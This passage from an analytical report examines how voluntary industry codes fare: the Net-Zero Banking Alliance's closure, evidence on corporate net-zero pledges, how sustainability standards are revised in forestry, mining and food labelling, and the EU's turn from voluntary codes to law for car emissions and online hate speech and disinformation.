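The Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not last as long. Banks founded it in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. A bank's own offices emit little, so members promised to cut the emissions of the companies and projects they financed, aiming for a net-zero economy by 2050. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

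Members began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas production. Six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and Canadian and Japanese lenders followed. Chronicle India's *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* reports that the alliance softened its climate goals in 2025. On 27 August its steering group still asked members to vote on ending membership altogether, according to UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance. The members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October.

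Unlike in the earlier cases, political pressure discouraged companies from taking part. Congress and the FTC had threatened online advertisers with a law because they were doing too little. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged banks broke antitrust rules simply by belonging to the alliance. Membership, which had once protected banks from criticism, had become a legal risk. In the preemption model, a code lapses when the threat of legislation fades, but the banks had a stronger reason to leave because staying might have brought a penalty. A similar alliance of asset managers had suspended its activities earlier in the year, shortly after BlackRock left it.

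The alliance's guidance remains available as a framework that any bank may use. A spokesperson told ESG Dive that banks would help decide over the next six to twelve months how to continue the work. Each bank now decides whether to keep its targets and no longer answers to fellow members. Leaving did not require a bank to drop its own target or lend more to oil companies, so the closure is much better evidence about the collective promise than about lending.

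### More pledges, and somewhat better ones

The number of corporate pledges kept growing while the bankers' alliance was falling apart. In a sample of 1,974 large companies, Dietz and Hastreiter counted 34 long-term net-zero commitments in 2019 and 1,276 in 2024. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that 63 percent of the large listed companies it follows had net-zero targets, and that these companies earned 70 percent of the revenue of the Forbes Global 2000. The number of American companies with net-zero targets rose from 279 to 304 in a year, even though the federal government abandoned its national target. According to Tonello's *Emission Impossible* (2026), about 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed some kind of climate target in 2025, compared with 34 percent of the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller firms.

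SBTi had approved targets for more than 10,000 companies by January 2026 and more than 11,000 by the middle of the year. These totals include small firms and companies with near-term targets. In July 2025, only a little over 1,900 companies had an approved net-zero target.

The quality of pledges has improved more slowly. Just over two-thirds of the large companies with net-zero targets had a plan for meeting them in 2025. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025) reports that a third intended to rely on forests and other natural carbon removal, but only 4 percent had set a separate target for removals. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of its emissions a company plans to cut and how much it plans to offset. The Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor-led project that grades companies' climate management, found that the share of companies disclosing their important scope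 3 emissions rose from 36 to 49 percent between 2023 and 2024. But very few could show clearly how they would meet their pledges, according to the London School of Economics, which hosts the project's data.

### Do companies with targets cut emissions more?

Companies with approved targets cut their emissions faster than others, and SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* cites several studies that show this. It is hard to tell how much the targets contribute because, as with Responsible Care, companies choose whether to join. A company that already plans to close its coal boilers can have a target approved at little extra cost.

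*The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) covers over 22,000 listed companies. Their average carbon footprint grew by 6 percent a year, while that of companies with SBTi approval shrank by 4 percent. Coqueret and colleagues estimate that adopting a target led to an extra cut of 1.26 percent a year in emissions per unit of revenue. That adds up to a useful 12 percent or so over a decade, but it is far below the 9 percent a year they calculate is needed for a 90 percent cut over 25 years.

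Emissions per unit of revenue can also be misleading, because they fall whenever a company raises its prices. Among the companies that Dietz and Hastreiter studied, this measure fell about 25 percent between 2019 and 2023, but actual emissions fell only about 7 percent.

Other researchers have found that the benefit comes late or only for some types of emissions. Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *The role of science-based targets on carbon mitigation*, found significant cuts, but only several years after companies adopted a target. Schüder compared 3,113 listed firms and found improvements in scope 1 emissions but none in scope 3. Emissions from purchased electricity improved when the calculation counted contracts and certificates for clean power, but not when it used the actual mix of power on the local grid. The companies seem to have relied more on buying these contracts and certificates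 than on using cleaner electricity, though such purchases may help to finance new wind and solar farms.

The benefit may also come from outside checks. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) found no evidence that companies with SBTi targets cut their future emissions, after accounting for whether a third party had checked their emissions figures. Companies with checked figures cut their carbon intensity by 3.3 percent. Those companies had also reported 9.5 percent higher intensity than their peers, presumably because auditors find emissions that companies overlook. Companies choose whether to hire an auditor, so this result has its own selection problem. If the result holds up, the audit requirement in SBTi's Version 2.0 may matter more than that version's rules on targets.

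For net-zero pledges, Dietz and Hastreiter made the most careful attempt to deal with selection. They estimated how likely each company was to pledge, given its size, emissions, region, sector and quality of climate management, then paired companies that pledged with similar ones that had not yet pledged and compared how the two groups changed. In the matched sample of 906 companies, emissions mostly fell a little more after a pledge, but the uncertainty was so wide that the data fit a modest cut and no cut equally well.

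Companies that pledged improved their management more than other companies did, but only on demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios or charging their own divisions for carbon. Among those that pledged in 2021, the improvement began the year before the announcement, so the pledge may have publicised a decision that managers had already made. On basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, companies without pledges were catching up. This makes pledges look less effective in the comparison, although pledges may have caused some of the catching up by changing what investors expect of all companies.

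### A failure, or a committed core?

John Lang, who leads Net Zero Tracker, argues that talk of a "net zero recession" is overblown. In a statement published by the Blavatnik School of Government, he said that backtracking "is confined to fossil fuels and their financiers" and that more companies were moving on to real cuts. If he is right, a core of committed companies has persisted as political conditions turned against them. The growth in American pledges after the federal government withdrew is good evidence for this view, since those companies had little to gain from the government by making them.

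But Lang's claim is too strong. Unilever, Walmart and Procter & Gamble are neither oil companies nor banks, and they let their SBTi commitments lapse in March 2024, eight months before the election. Most of the abandoned targets for 2020 had disappeared even earlier. Political hostility can explain why the banking alliance collapsed when it did, but not these earlier failures, which had more to do with the difficulty of scope 3 and the lack of any penalty for giving up.

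Three-fifths of the companies with 2020 targets met them, and most of the evidence on emissions points towards a small reduction, so calling the pledges a failure also goes too far. Some of the pledges are probably genuine, but how much they amount to is unknown, because the counts record only which companies have made pledges and give a small firm the same weight as Microsoft. Many interim targets fall due in 2030, and they are much harder to meet than the 2020 targets were. SBTi's new end-of-target assessments will mostly come too late for them, since a company with a five-year target approved in 2027 will not have to account for it until about 2032.

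## Who revises a code, and in which direction

Like SBTi's net-zero standard, some other codes have added procedures while leaving their costly requirements unchanged or reducing them. The direction of a revision depends largely on who can propose changes, who votes on them and who can credibly threaten to leave.

### How a revision works

Organisations that write sustainability standards mostly revise them in a similar way, described in *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022). They publish a draft and invite comments for at least 60 days, and sometimes hold one or two shorter rounds afterwards. They post the comments and may explain how they responded. A standards committee then approves the text and sends it to a higher body for a final decision. Anyone may comment, but companies can also talk to the drafters in private before the consultation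 opens.

Voting rules differ more. The Mining Association of Canada gives every full member a seat on its board, and when the board cannot agree, a committee of 14 board members decides. According to *New Self-Governance*, guidelines from ISEAL, an alliance of standard-setting organisations, favour "consensus" without requiring unanimity, so one objector cannot block a change. An AI developer usually writes and approves its own framework.

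In The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, the public policy scholar Stephen Maurer explains why large customers share votes on standards they could often impose on their suppliers. Suppliers know most about what is feasible, but they may keep quiet if customers could use the information to demand more, so customers give them votes to block such demands. Customers also give votes to advocacy groups, because a standard looks more credible when its likely critics helped to write it.

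A firm that loses a vote can still leave, and the threat to leave gives it influence beyond its vote. Many standard-setters depend on fees from the companies that use their logos. The Canadian mining association charges members according to their assets in Canada, so it loses the most money when a company with large Canadian operations resigns.

### Which comments change the text

Van der Ven tested whether public consultation makes standards stricter. He collected 7,945 comments submitted between 2012 and 2019 on eight standards, for products ranging from farmed trout to jewellery. Two research assistants recorded what each comment asked for and whether the next version of the standard changed to match.

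Companies and their associations wrote 39 percent of the comments, or about two-thirds of those with an identifiable author. Advocacy groups wrote 11 percent and auditors 7 percent, while two-fifths were anonymous. Most comments approved the existing wording or asked for clarification, and 92 percent had no visible effect on the text. The other 8 percent mostly made it clearer or weaker.

| What the comment asked for | Comments | Followed by a matching change | Share |
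|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker rule | 845 | 240 | 28.4 percent |
| A clearer rule | 1,799 | 256 | 14.2 percent |
| A stricter rule | 519 | 42 | 8.1 percent |

Nearly six comments seeking weaker rules succeeded for every one that succeeded in strengthening them. People asked for weaker rules 1.6 times as often as for stronger ones, and those requests were 3.5 times as likely to succeed.

Comments from companies were less likely than other comments to change a standard, except when they asked for a weaker rule. But 55 percent of company comments only approved the existing text, which cannot lead to a change, so their low success rate is poor evidence that companies lacked influence. Comments from small businesses succeeded somewhat more often than those from other commenters. Of the successful small-business comments, 51 percent weakened a standard and 2 percent strengthened one.

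Van der Ven suggests that standard-setters accept weaker rules because these make it easier to recruit companies. Some of the difference may also come from drafting. A committee can delete a requirement quickly, but when it is asked for stronger "due diligence", someone has to work out what the new rule should be.

One farming standard received 6,844 of the comments, or 86 percent, so the totals mostly reflect a single consultation. Even so, comments calling for weaker rules were the type most likely to succeed at five of the six organisations.

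The more serious limitation is that people were commenting on a draft, and a standard can end up weaker than its draft but stricter than the version it replaces. Suppose a farm standard allows 50 grams of a pesticide per hectare, a draft lowers the limit to 30, and the final version sets it at 40. The successful comments weakened the draft, but the standard still got stricter. SBTi's revision followed this pattern on clean electricity, where the final text dropped the draft's hourly matching rule but added a duty to disclose. Consultation therefore seems to slow tightening, and whether a code tightens at all depends on what its drafters propose.

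### Two forestry programmes and a dispute about convergence

Two rival organizations write codes for American forestry. Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and the industry's trade association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative friendlier to industry. Together, their codes cover about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland.

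Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the two rulebooks on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC did so faster and in ways that were more likely to cost landowners money. Most of the changes came in 2010, when the FSC alone added requirements on 16 issues, almost all of them ecological, such as clearcutting, soil and species at risk. The SFI alone added requirements on four. Its new rules mostly concerned training, public education, the appearance of logged land and the efficient use of felled trees. A timber company might do much of this anyway, and the rest improves the whole industry's reputation.

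The FSC and SFI differed most on rules that restrict logging. By 2016 the FSC prohibited converting forest to other uses except in limited cases, while the SFI had no specific policy on this. The FSC also required landowners to map and protect old-growth forest, whereas the SFI asked them to support conservation programmes but did not ask them to identify or restore old growth on their own land. In 2010, however, even the FSC removed some requirements on community benefits and land tenure.

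Maurer reached a different conclusion, arguing that competition for the same supporters forces rival standards to evolve, and that in lumber the differences between them "have grown steadily smaller over time." Kadam (2022), in *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts*, also found convergence, but between each programme and international protocols for sustainable forestry. These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the answer depends on what one measures.

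| Measure | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|
| Range of issues covered, 2008–2016 | Little change |
| Prescriptiveness on ecological issues, 2010 | Widened, with the FSC further ahead |
| Prescriptiveness on industry capacity and reputation, 2010 | Widened, with the SFI further ahead |
| Prescriptiveness, 2015 revision | Narrowed on three issues |
| Agreement with international protocols | Both programmes converge with the protocols |

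The SFI often covers the same subject as the FSC in similar language but without a compulsory threshold, so the two programmes look similar to someone who compares their tables of contents. Both programmes were several years old by 2008, so the gap between them could have narrowed early and widened later.

The best evidence for Maurer's mechanism is the 2015 revision, in which the SFI tightened its rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land. Those rules probably cost the industry money, and the FSC was already stricter on all three. But those are three issues out of 48, and each organisation mostly added the kind of rule its founders cared about.

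The stricter programme has not displaced its rivals. *Seeing the trees for the forest* (2022) reports that adoption of FSC certification has stagnated worldwide, although it is still growing in some countries. The paper explores several possible explanations, including competition from other standards and the role of governments.

### Hollowing and fortifying in Canadian mining

When an industry has only one code, the same bargaining happens inside it. The Mining Association of Canada launched Towards Sustainable Mining in 2004, after Canadian companies had caused several serious waste spills abroad and a 1999 survey had found that the public thought even less of mining than of tobacco. Every member must take part. Each site grades itself from C to AAA, the association publishes the grades, and an outside verifier checks them every three years. The grades mostly measure management systems,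 like certification under Responsible Care.

*Inside the Velvet Glove* (Buchanan and Barnett, 2022) examines how the programme survived after outside changes made participation less valuable to firms. The association kept the programme together by relaxing the parts of its code that were expensive to follow ("hollowing") and strengthening the parts that were cheap to follow ("fortifying").

An episode in Buchanan's earlier thesis, *Trade Associations and the Strategic Framing of Change* (2016), appears to contain both. The thesis drew on 102 interviews and the association's internal archives. The association had added sections on biodiversity and on health and safety. One large member refused to report on either, saying that they added no value to its business, and came close to leaving. Someone in the room recalled that a company that skipped part of the programme could not be a member,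 but that the association also felt "we can't not have you be a member."

The association kept both sections and reduced the work of reporting. A site with at least an A on every indicator in a section could now skip its self-assessment in the two years between outside checks. That fits the definition of hollowing, because it cut the number of assessments per cycle from three to one. The association also set up a disciplinary procedure to discourage other members from refusing, which could end with the board asking a company to leave. This seems like fortifying, because it made the programme look firmer but added no work for companies that were already reporting.

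There were reasons for the concession. Inspectors often spend less time on good performers, and without the concession a major company might have left the programme. But a site can deteriorate in two years, and local residents would not see a new grade until the next outside check. The concession may not have lasted, since an association representative more recently told The Assay, in *The Mining Association of Canada*, that sites assess themselves every year.

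Buchanan's chronology also suggests why members had become harder to please. In 2010 Parliament rejected, by 140 votes to 134, a bill to penalise mining companies for misconduct abroad, and in 2012 the government shortened environmental reviews of large projects. Members had accepted the programme partly to avoid regulation, so its costs would have been harder to justify if regulation seemed less likely.

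Meanwhile the programme kept growing. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Sustainability news* (2007), the programme set standards in four areas at the time of its first outside verification. Buchanan counted 23 indicators in six sections, and The Assay's interview gives 34. Counting indicators would not reveal a risk that Buchanan and Barnett warn about, which is that adjustments can make a code stricter in some respects but less able to solve the problem it was written for.

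### What happened when a food label became stricter

Three multinational food manufacturers launched the Choices label in the Netherlands in 2006 to mark healthier products. A scientific committee with members from universities and government set limits on sugar, salt, fat and calories, and a minimum for fibre, in 22 product categories. Companies decided which products to submit, so any that disliked the criteria could stop applying without having to threaten anyone. The committee revised the criteria in 2010, making some stricter and others looser.

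In *Changing the rules of the game*, Garst, Blok and Omta (2024) followed 76 firms and 3,577 certified products until 2015. They expected firms whose products lost the label to improve the recipes and have the products certified again. They had 1,354 observations, one for each combination of firm, product category and year. The table shows how many products a firm had certified, on average, per category per year.

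| | Before the revision | After the revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm had products in the category that lost the label | 3.88 | 1.56 | −59.7 percent |
| All the firm's products in the category still qualified | 1.46 | 1.40 | −3.8 percent |

The first change minus the second is a loss of about 2.3 certifications a year, or 2.1 after adjusting for firm type and size. The few small and medium-sized retailers stopped certifying products in the affected categories altogether. Among producers, small ones cut back most in those categories, by 82 percent, compared with 25 percent for large ones. But small producers also certified 48 percent less in categories where no product had lost the label, so some were losing interest anyway.

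The true effect may have been smaller. Firms tended to certify their existing products when they joined and fewer new ones later. Those in the affected categories had certified far more products at the start, so their rate had further to fall even without a revision. After the revision, they certified at about the same rate as other firms. On the other hand, the sample leaves out firms that quit less than a year after the revision.

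A better standard can be worth having even if it leads to fewer certifications. If the number of labelled products had also fallen by 60 percent, each remaining product would have needed to provide about two and a half times the public health benefit to compensate. Garst and colleagues could not measure this benefit because they had no sales figures and no data on the companies' uncertified products.

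The researchers think companies cut back because nobody noticed. Shoppers could not tell a product that had lost the label from one whose maker had never joined, and the programme did not publish how many products each firm had certified. Supermarket price wars had also left manufacturers with less money for new recipes. The Choices Foundation, which ran the label, paid for part of the research but had no influence on its conclusions.

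### Tightening a code without losing its members

An organisation that tightens its code may lose members or certified products, but if it leaves the code alone, critics may stop trusting it. The Choices label had both problems. Stricter criteria reduced certification after 2010, and a public debate about the label's legitimacy began in 2015, just after another revision. In 2016 the health ministry withdrew its endorsement, which the label needed under European rules, and the foundation closed in 2018.

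Grades can make the choice less stark. A product that narrowly missed a new limit lost the Dutch label altogether, while a Canadian mine that misses a new requirement gets a lower grade and stays in the programme. The Mining Association of Canada describes the scale as a way to move companies from good practice to excellence. Its head told Mining Technology that membership had grown by a third in five years, so compulsory participation does not seem to have driven companies away. But grading also lets a company stay at the bottom of the scale.

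Publishing each company's results addresses that weakness, and Garst and colleagues recommend it for product labels. Choices never tried it, so their data cannot show that it would have worked. The chief executives of INPO's member companies responded strongly to seeing one another's grades, but they were also under pressure from a regulator and an insurer.

It also helps if members lose something valuable by leaving. A mining company that rejects the Canadian programme gives up its seat in one of the country's most powerful lobby groups. This threat works less well against the largest members, because the association most needs to keep them. Pressure from customers is stronger. Maurer argues that once enough large buyers insist on a standard, suppliers lose money by serving only the buyers who don't insist on it. He thinks this requires big customers, and suppliers with high fixed costs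 and thin profit margins, which excludes many industries.

Consultations could be fairer too. Van der Ven recommends that standard-setters disclose who commented and whose comments they adopted, and involve people before a technical draft exists. He also suggests testing whether balancing participation or weighting comments would lead to stricter standards.

A more ambitious reform is to take revision away from the trade association. Mining groups, including the World Gold Council, have drafted a Consolidated Mining Standard to reduce the number of frameworks companies report against. Modern Mining (2026) reported in May that the partners planned to launch it later in the year, with an independent secretariat and a board drawn from several interest groups. That should make it harder for one large company to weaken the text through bargaining. But outside experts also wrote the Dutch criteria,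 and the companies that disliked them submitted fewer products.

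## From voluntary code to binding law: European car emissions and online platforms

Companies can weaken a voluntary code by threatening to leave it, but they lose that threat once a legislature regulates the subject. European carmakers missed the main target in their voluntary agreement, and the European Union replaced it with a lower limit backed by fines. For online platforms, the EU kept two voluntary codes and attached legal consequences to them. This is co-regulation, in which an industry writes a code and a public authority approves it, supervises it or gives it legal effects. The EU has since used a similar arrangement for AI models.

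### The carmakers' promise

In 1995 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, announced a goal of cutting the average new car's carbon dioxide emissions to 120 grams per kilometre. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2007), the original deadline was 2005 and the EU postponed it three times. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) offered a weaker target, an average of 140 grams by 2008, which CORDIS's *Agreement on CO2 emissions from cars* describes as a cut of about 25 percent. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same average by 2009. The Commission accepted these promises and relied on them, together with fuel economy labels and taxes, until 2007.

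The agreement was easier to check than most codes because it had a numerical target, a deadline, a standard laboratory test and annual public reports. The emissions figures below are in grams per kilometre and come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). The last column shows what emissions would have been if ACEA's members had made equal annual cuts from 185 grams in 1995 to reach their target.

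| Year | European makers (ACEA) | Japanese makers | Korean makers | Steady path to ACEA's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 | 167.7 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 | 164.2 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 | 160.8 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 | 157.3 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 | 153.8 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 | 150.4 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 | 146.9 |
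| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 | 143.5 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 | 140.0 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 | |

ACEA's members were close to the steady path in 2000 and 13 grams above it by 2006. They still met their interim target for 2003, a range of 165 to 170 grams, because it required much less than steady progress. In 2005 an EU source told Just Auto that European carmakers would end up between 145 and 148 grams. The source said this was "pretty common knowledge within the commission" but politically incorrect to say. The 2008 figure was even higher, at 152.3 grams, which meant ACEA had made a little under three-quarters of the cut it promised.

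The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of their target. Their deadline was a year later than the European makers', and by then the financial crisis had changed what people bought and several governments were paying drivers to scrap old cars.

Progress was fastest after February 2007, when the Commission said it would propose a law. Emissions from ACEA's cars fell by 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and by 4.9 grams a year over the next three years. The Commission thought carmakers might have begun preparing for the new rules, which would fit the theory that industries act when legislation looks likely. But the financial crisis and the scrappage schemes came in the same period, so the threat of a law probably explains only part of the change.

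DieselNet's *EU* calls the agreement an important factor in Europe's shift to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre than petrol cars but more of some pollutants that damage people's lungs. Carmakers had promised to reduce only carbon dioxide emissions, and diesel was a convenient way to do it.

### The 2009 regulation and its later relaxation

The EU adopted a regulation in April 2009 that set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars and a target of 95 grams for 2020. The most important change may have been that each manufacturer got its own limit, which was higher if its cars were heavier. ACEA had promised an average for all its members, so a company that made high-emitting cars could rely on others to bring the average down.

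It also set fines for manufacturers that exceeded their limits. Until 2018 a manufacturer owed €5 per car sold for the first gram over its limit, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars averaging 5 grams over its limit would owe €235 per car, or €235 million.

The carmakers still won concessions. In 2007 the Commission had wanted the equivalent of 120 grams by 2012. Engine technology would bring the average down to 130, and measures such as better tyres and biofuels would provide the rest. The regulation applied the 130-gram limit to only 65 percent of each company's new cars in 2012, rising to all of them in 2015. By the Commission's calculation, the industry as a whole had already met the 2012 requirement in 2009. The law was therefore lenient at first, as voluntary codes often are, but it set dates for stricter requirements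 and penalties for companies that failed to meet them.

Legislators can also loosen a law. Later rules required a further cut in average emissions from 2025 and a 100 percent cut by 2035, which would end sales of new carbon-emitting cars. In 2025 the EU allowed carmakers to average their emissions over 2025 to 2027, so a company that missed the limit in 2025 could avoid a fine by doing better in the next two years. That December, the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 requirement to a 90 percent cut, with carmakers compensating for the remaining emissions with low-carbon European steel or cleaner fuels. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments, and the debate continued into 2026.

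These changes came about partly because the industry said the requirements cost too much, which is also why voluntary codes weaken. But a carmaker cannot withdraw from a regulation, and relaxing one takes a public vote. Even a 90 percent cut would be far stricter than anything the carmakers offered in 1998.

### The hate speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed a three-page code on illegal hate speech, which the Commission had promoted and helped to negotiate. They promised to review most user reports of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the content if necessary.

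*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the Commission checked compliance. In each round of about six weeks, civil society groups reported posts that they considered illegal under national law. They first reported a post as ordinary users, and if the company ignored the report, they could send it again through a channel reserved for trusted organisations. They recorded what the company did and sent the results to the Commission. Twelve groups made 600 reports in the first round, according to the European Commission (2016), and 36 organisations made 3,634 in the seventh.

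| Results published | Share of reported posts removed | Share of reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28 percent | 40 percent |
| May 2017 | 59 percent | 51 percent |
| January 2018 | 70 percent | 81 percent |
| February 2019 | 72 percent | 89 percent |
| June 2020 | 71 percent | 90 percent |
| October 2021 | 62.5 percent | 81 percent |
| November 2022 | 63.6 percent | 64 percent |

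The early improvement was large, and the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credited much of it to the code. But in 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to deal with reports of illegal content. That gave the companies a strong reason to hire more reviewers even without the code.

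The later decline was sharper for speed than for removals. Facebook's removal rate fell from 87.6 percent in 2020 to 69.1 percent in 2022. YouTube's fell from 79.7 to 58.8 percent and then rose to 90.4, so a single company's results can change a lot between rounds. The overall rate also depends on which platforms received the reports. In the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), Twitter received 30 percent of the reports and removed only 45 percent of the reported posts. Without Twitter, the overall removal rate would have been about 71 percent.

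Every company monitored in 2022 still met the 24-hour promise, because the promise covers only a majority of reports. The share of reports handled within 24 hours could therefore fall from 90 to 64 percent without breaking it. When the companies revised the code in 2025, they left the threshold at 50 percent, where it had been for nine years.

The official results probably also overstate the companies' compliance. The Commission told them roughly when each round would take place, and they could detect unusual patterns of reporting. One participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments "takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. A Commission official denied that this knowledge affected how companies treated hate speech. But a coalition of groups called sCAN ran its own rounds at other times and found that, with few exceptions, platforms removed less within 24 hours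 than they did during official tests. A longer project, SafeNet, collected between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform in 2023 and 2024, and found that most of the companies fell well short of their commitments on average.

### Monitoring under the revised code

The Commission held no official testing rounds between 2022 and late 2025, while the companies negotiated a new version of the code. Twelve services, including X (formerly Twitter), had signed it by the time testing resumed. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reported that the five platforms that received relevant reports reviewed most of them within 24 hours, as they had promised. The trade publication Electron Libre put the overall removal rate at 60.6 percent, slightly below the 2022 figure, but the Commission had changed its method and warned against comparing the two.

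INACH, a network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the monitoring, published its own figures. The removal rates below are for content that its members reported as ordinary users.

| Platform | Posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 61.6 percent | 76.9 percent |
| Facebook | 60.4 percent | 72.3 percent |
| X | about 53 percent | 55.0 percent |
| Instagram | 39.2 percent | 82.2 percent |
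| YouTube | 26.9 percent | 19.9 percent |

According to INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74 percent of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's favourable account. This may be partly because every monitored company except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. The Commission said many errors came from groups using the wrong reporting channel. Whether YouTube kept its promise or missed it by a wide margin depends on how one treats those cases.

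INACH also found that platforms sometimes hid a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere. Its members associated this practice mostly with X. If a post is illegal only in Spain, hiding it there may be the right response, but this makes removal rates harder to interpret.

Ordinary users' experience can differ a lot from the official results. The Slovak group digiQ found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content that people reported through the standard legal channel. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80 percent of the content online. The platforms removed more than 85 percent when expert organisations reported content through their special channels, according to *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* (INACH). These findings come from one group's monitoring, so they may not hold across the EU.

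### The disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a separate code on disinformation in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The code's 15 commitments covered matters such as political advertising, fake accounts and data for researchers, and each company chose which to accept.

The code had some effect before the 2019 European elections. The main platforms labelled political adverts and put them in searchable public libraries for the first time in the EU. Facebook's library listed about 444,000 political adverts between March and September, worth €31.5 million. *Cracking the Code*, an independent evaluation by Colliver, also found progress on political advertising, but concluded that the lack of enforcement undermined the code.

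The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) listed what was missing:

- **Definitions.** The companies had agreed to define "issue-based advertising", meaning adverts about subjects such as the economy or health. Only Facebook did so.
- **Measurements.** They reported impressive totals, such as 2.19 billion fake accounts that Facebook disabled in three months, but few figures for individual countries. The code had no common indicators for comparing one platform with another.
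- **Outside review.** They had promised to choose an independent organisation to review their reports, and never managed to hire one.
- **Sanctions.** Expulsion was the only penalty, and it depended on companies being willing to expel a peer.

Europe's media regulators, who had helped with the monitoring, reached similar conclusions. They suggested that a "co-regulatory backstop" might be necessary, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Disinformation*.

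The signatories adopted a much stronger version in 2022, after the Commission asked for one. It had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, many of which required companies to report figures. One required them to publish how many researchers had applied for access to data and how many they had turned down. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, this was for a time the only source of such numbers.

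The signatories still chose which measures to accept. Twitter left the code in May 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership. In January 2025, shortly before the code gained legal status, the remaining large platforms published new lists of the measures they would follow. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that has also signed the code, compared these with the 2022 lists. The table adds up its counts across each company's services.

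| Company | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change | Main cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (3 services) | 223 | 101 | −55 percent | Fact-checking, political advertising, support for researchers |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37 percent | Political advertising, some fact-checking |
| Google (3 services) | 216 | 155 | −28 percent | Fact-checking, political advertising |
| Meta (4 services) | 292 | 253 | −13 percent | Support for researchers, some tools for users |
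| Total | 845 | 581 | −31 percent | |

Some of the cuts were reasonable. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said the rules on political adverts no longer applied because they did not accept such adverts. All the platforms dropped a promise to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers, but by then EU law had its own rules on researchers' access to data.

Others are harder to defend. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks. But LinkedIn's own risk assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as high and listed working with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. TikTok kept some fact-checking promises only on condition that similar services did the same. That condition explicitly reflects the free-rider problem, since one large company's exit would release TikTok as well.

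The count treats every measure as equally important, and a company can still follow a measure it has dropped from its list. But the text of the code became much stricter in 2022. Three years later, the companies had committed to fewer of its measures, just as auditors were about to start checking them.

### What legal recognition made enforceable

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which entered into force in November 2022, requires platforms to let users report illegal content, explain their moderation decisions and handle appeals. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the wider risks they create, such as those to elections, and take steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

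The act also allows the Commission and a board of national regulators to recognise voluntary codes. They endorsed the revised hate speech code in January 2025 and the disinformation code in February, though the latter's new status took effect only on 1 July. For the largest services, recognition had two main consequences:

1. An independent auditor must check every year whether the company has kept the commitments it accepted. If the findings are negative, the company has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations and report back.
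2. The Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a company has done enough about its risks. Democracy Reporting International explains that a company that declines a commitment should be able to show that its alternative works at least as well.

The commitments remain voluntary after recognition. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that any signatory may withdraw from the disinformation code. Auditors check only the measures a company has accepted, so a company can reduce what it has to prove by accepting fewer. The benchmark is supposed to prevent this, but it will do so only if the Commission is willing to challenge companies for declining measures.

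Early assessments suggest that many signatories were not complying before the audits began. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by Europe's network of fact-checkers (EFCSN), examined platforms' reports on the second half of 2024 and found that platforms still did not fully comply with the relevant commitments. The network objected that some had ignored their promises for years, then formally abandoned them while still presenting themselves as signatories. Fact-checkers have a stake in this because platforms pay some of them under arrangements that the code encourages.

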